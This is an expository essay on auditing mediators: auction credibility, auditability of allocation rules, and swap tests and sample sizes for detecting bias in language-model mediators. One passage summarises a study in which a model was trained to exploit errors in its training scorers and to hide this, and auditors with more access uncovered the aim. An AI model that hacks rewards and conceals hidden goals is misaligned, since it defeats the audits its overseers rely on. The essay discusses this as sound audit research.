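An auction with rising prices gives up the first property, but an auctioneer who invents a rival bid risks making the real bidder drop out. A sealed auction in which winners pay their own bids gives up the second property, but the winner can easily check the price. However, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that the revenue-maximising version of this sealed auction stops being credible when only the seller knows what selling the item costs them. These results are about sellers seeking revenue, but they suggest that mediators should disclose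 any stake they have in the terms.

In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2023) measure how many participants, in the worst case, must share information with each other to detect that the published rule wasn't followed. A group detects a departure if the published rule couldn't have produced its members' results, whatever everyone else answered.

One party can sometimes detect that a mediator has departed from its rule without seeing the other's answers. Suppose the mediator is meant to propose the median of the tenant's ideal time, the owner's ideal time and a default of 10 pm. If the tenant's ideal is 9.12 pm, the median must lie between 9.12 and 10 pm whatever the owner says, so the tenant can tell that a proposal of 10.30 breaks the rule. To check a proposal of 9.40, the tenant needs the owner's answer. If there are only two parties and they pool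 their answers, they can always detect a departure from a fixed rule, because they have all the answers the rule uses.

Large groups have more difficulty proving that a mediator departed from its rule. If five people vote between two statements and the mediator announces the wrong winner, three people have to compare votes to prove it. Grigoryan and Möller show that everyone must compare information under deferred acceptance, a method for assigning school places. Many US cities adopted this method, possibly because it lets parents rank schools honestly. Under immediate acceptance, an older method without that advantage, two people's information is always enough. Undetected departures from the rules can be common in practice. When Chicago's school inspectors checked more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, nearly 6,900 failed.

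Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, ask for less information from each person. They call a rule auditable if a single rival outcome can disprove any false result. Each person says only whether they prefer the announced outcome or the rival, so the rest of their ranking stays private.

A vote on whether to replace the current draft with one new draft meets this condition, because the two parties' votes determine the result, but fallback bargaining doesn't meet it. Suppose the tenant ranks deal B first and deal D second, while the owner ranks D first and B fourth. Fallback bargaining chooses D. If the tenant instead ranks D fourth and the owner ranks B second, it chooses B. In both cases the tenant prefers B to D and the owner prefers D to B, so those two preferences aren't enough to check whether the mediator announced the right deal.

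*Ordinal Simplicity and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Ünver, 2024), a later version of this work, also finds that in settings without payments, strategy-proof rules that are simple to audit use only rankings. This is a further advantage of mediators that don't ask for numerical utilities, because a party can confirm that it prefers one draft to another, but nobody can confirm that a draft is worth exactly 70 to it.

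### Running a swap test

If a language model chooses or writes the terms, the parties can't recompute the result from a formula, but they can test the model on many disputes and look for a pattern. In a swap test, the auditor runs each dispute twice, exchanging the parties' names and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the bar closes at 10 pm when Anna is the tenant and Ben is the owner, and at 10.20 when they swap. The tenant wants early closing and the owner wants late closing, so Anna did better than Ben in both roles. If the closing time is the same in both runs, the pair is undecided.

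Among the decided pairs, a mediator that treats names alike should favour Anna about half of the time. The number of pairs needed to detect a tilt depends on its size. Let q be the share of decided pairs that the tilt gives to the favoured name. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt, the number is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)²

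The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Tilt among decided pairs | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 190 |
| 55–45 | about 780 |
| 52–48 | about 4,900 |

If only one pair in five is decided, detecting a 55–45 tilt takes about 3,900 pairs, or 7,800 runs. The disputes should also differ, because running the bar case 780 times would show how the mediator treats Anna and Ben in that case, but not in disputes about rent or custody. A party with a single dispute therefore can't establish a small bias alone and has to rely on tests by the developer or an independent auditor.

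Even with 780 decided pairs, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing a 55–45 tilt, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove neutrality. The auditor should also report the size of the differences, because a mediator might favour Anna by one minute in 55% of pairs, or favour the names equally often but give Ben much larger gains. If the auditor tests a fair mediator with 20 different pairs of names, on average one of the 20 tests will show a tilt at the 5% level by chance.

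A mediator that treats Anna and Ben alike may still favour owners over tenants. To test for this, the auditor can write a version in which the owner of the building lives upstairs and a tenant runs the bar. The wishes and legal positions should stay the same as far as possible. This is harder than changing names, because owning the building may affect what happens in court, and a mediator should respond to that difference.

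### Changing the wording, units and starting draft

Swap tests can miss a bias that depends on how the parties write or how the mediator sets up the case. To check for this, the auditor can rewrite one party's submission in a more formal style, change the order of the submissions, express closing time in minutes instead of hours, or have the mediator start from a different draft. Radharapu and colleagues took similar precautions by limiting arguments to 100 words and varying the order in which their judges saw them.

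These changes can also interact. Two assignments of names, two orders, three writing styles, two sets of units and three starting drafts make

2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72

versions of each dispute. A hundred disputes would need 7,200 runs, which is feasible for a program but not for a human mediator, who would soon recognise the case. If the terms vary, the auditor should report the range as well as the average. A mediator whose first draft decides the closing time isn't neutral in any useful sense, even if the early and late results cancel out over many cases.

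### Rare biases and hidden aims

Random tests are good at finding frequent biases but poor at finding rare ones. If a bias appears in one case in 1,000, the chance that it doesn't appear in n random cases is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

cases. Seeing the bias once doesn't mean recognising it, because one strange proposal among 3,000 could look like an ordinary mistake. If someone has trained the mediator to favour a particular company, and the company's name never appears in the test cases, more testing won't help.

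The auditor therefore also needs to examine the model itself and how its developer trained it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether such an audit can reveal a hidden aim. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the aim then looked for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams found the aim by searching the training data, testing the model's responses and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

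This shows that auditors can find a planted aim when they have enough access. It doesn't show how often they would find an aim that arose by accident, or one that a skilled developer had tried to hide from these methods. An audit that finds nothing therefore doesn't rule out a hidden aim. Like the fourth team, the parties in an ordinary dispute can only exchange messages with the mediator. Tessler and colleagues want developers of AI mediators to use tools that continuously examine a model's internal workings to check that it still follows the principles built into its design. A single inspection before launch would miss any change that a later update introduced.

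### Confidentiality and open logs

The most useful log for an audit is also the most damaging if it leaks. Suppose the parties agree that the bar will close at 10 pm, and the log shows that the tenant would have accepted 11. If the log leaks, the owner learns that it could have held out for the extra hour, and can use this when the agreement comes up for renewal. Parties who expect the log to become public may also be less open with the mediator.

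The parties can check a result without open logs. Each party can keep a complete record of its own answers and verify that the mediator copied them correctly. An independent auditor who owes confidentiality to both can then compare the records and recompute the result. The parties have to trust the auditor, but the auditor needs no influence over the terms. Grigoryan and Möller point to cryptographic methods, developed mainly for auctions, that can improve transparency while keeping people's information private. These methods suit a fixed rule better than a language model that writes its own drafts.

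How much information an audit reveals also depends on the rule. To check a vote on one change to a draft, a party needs only the other side's yes or no, but to check fallback bargaining, it may need much of the other side's ranking. A mediator that handles sensitive disputes therefore has a reason to choose voting, even if fallback bargaining would sometimes find a better compromise.

Swap tests avoid most of this conflict because they can use invented disputes. A developer can publish every submission, draft and result without exposing a real party. But invented cases may differ from real ones, so an auditor should also examine a random sample of real cases in confidence and publish only the totals.
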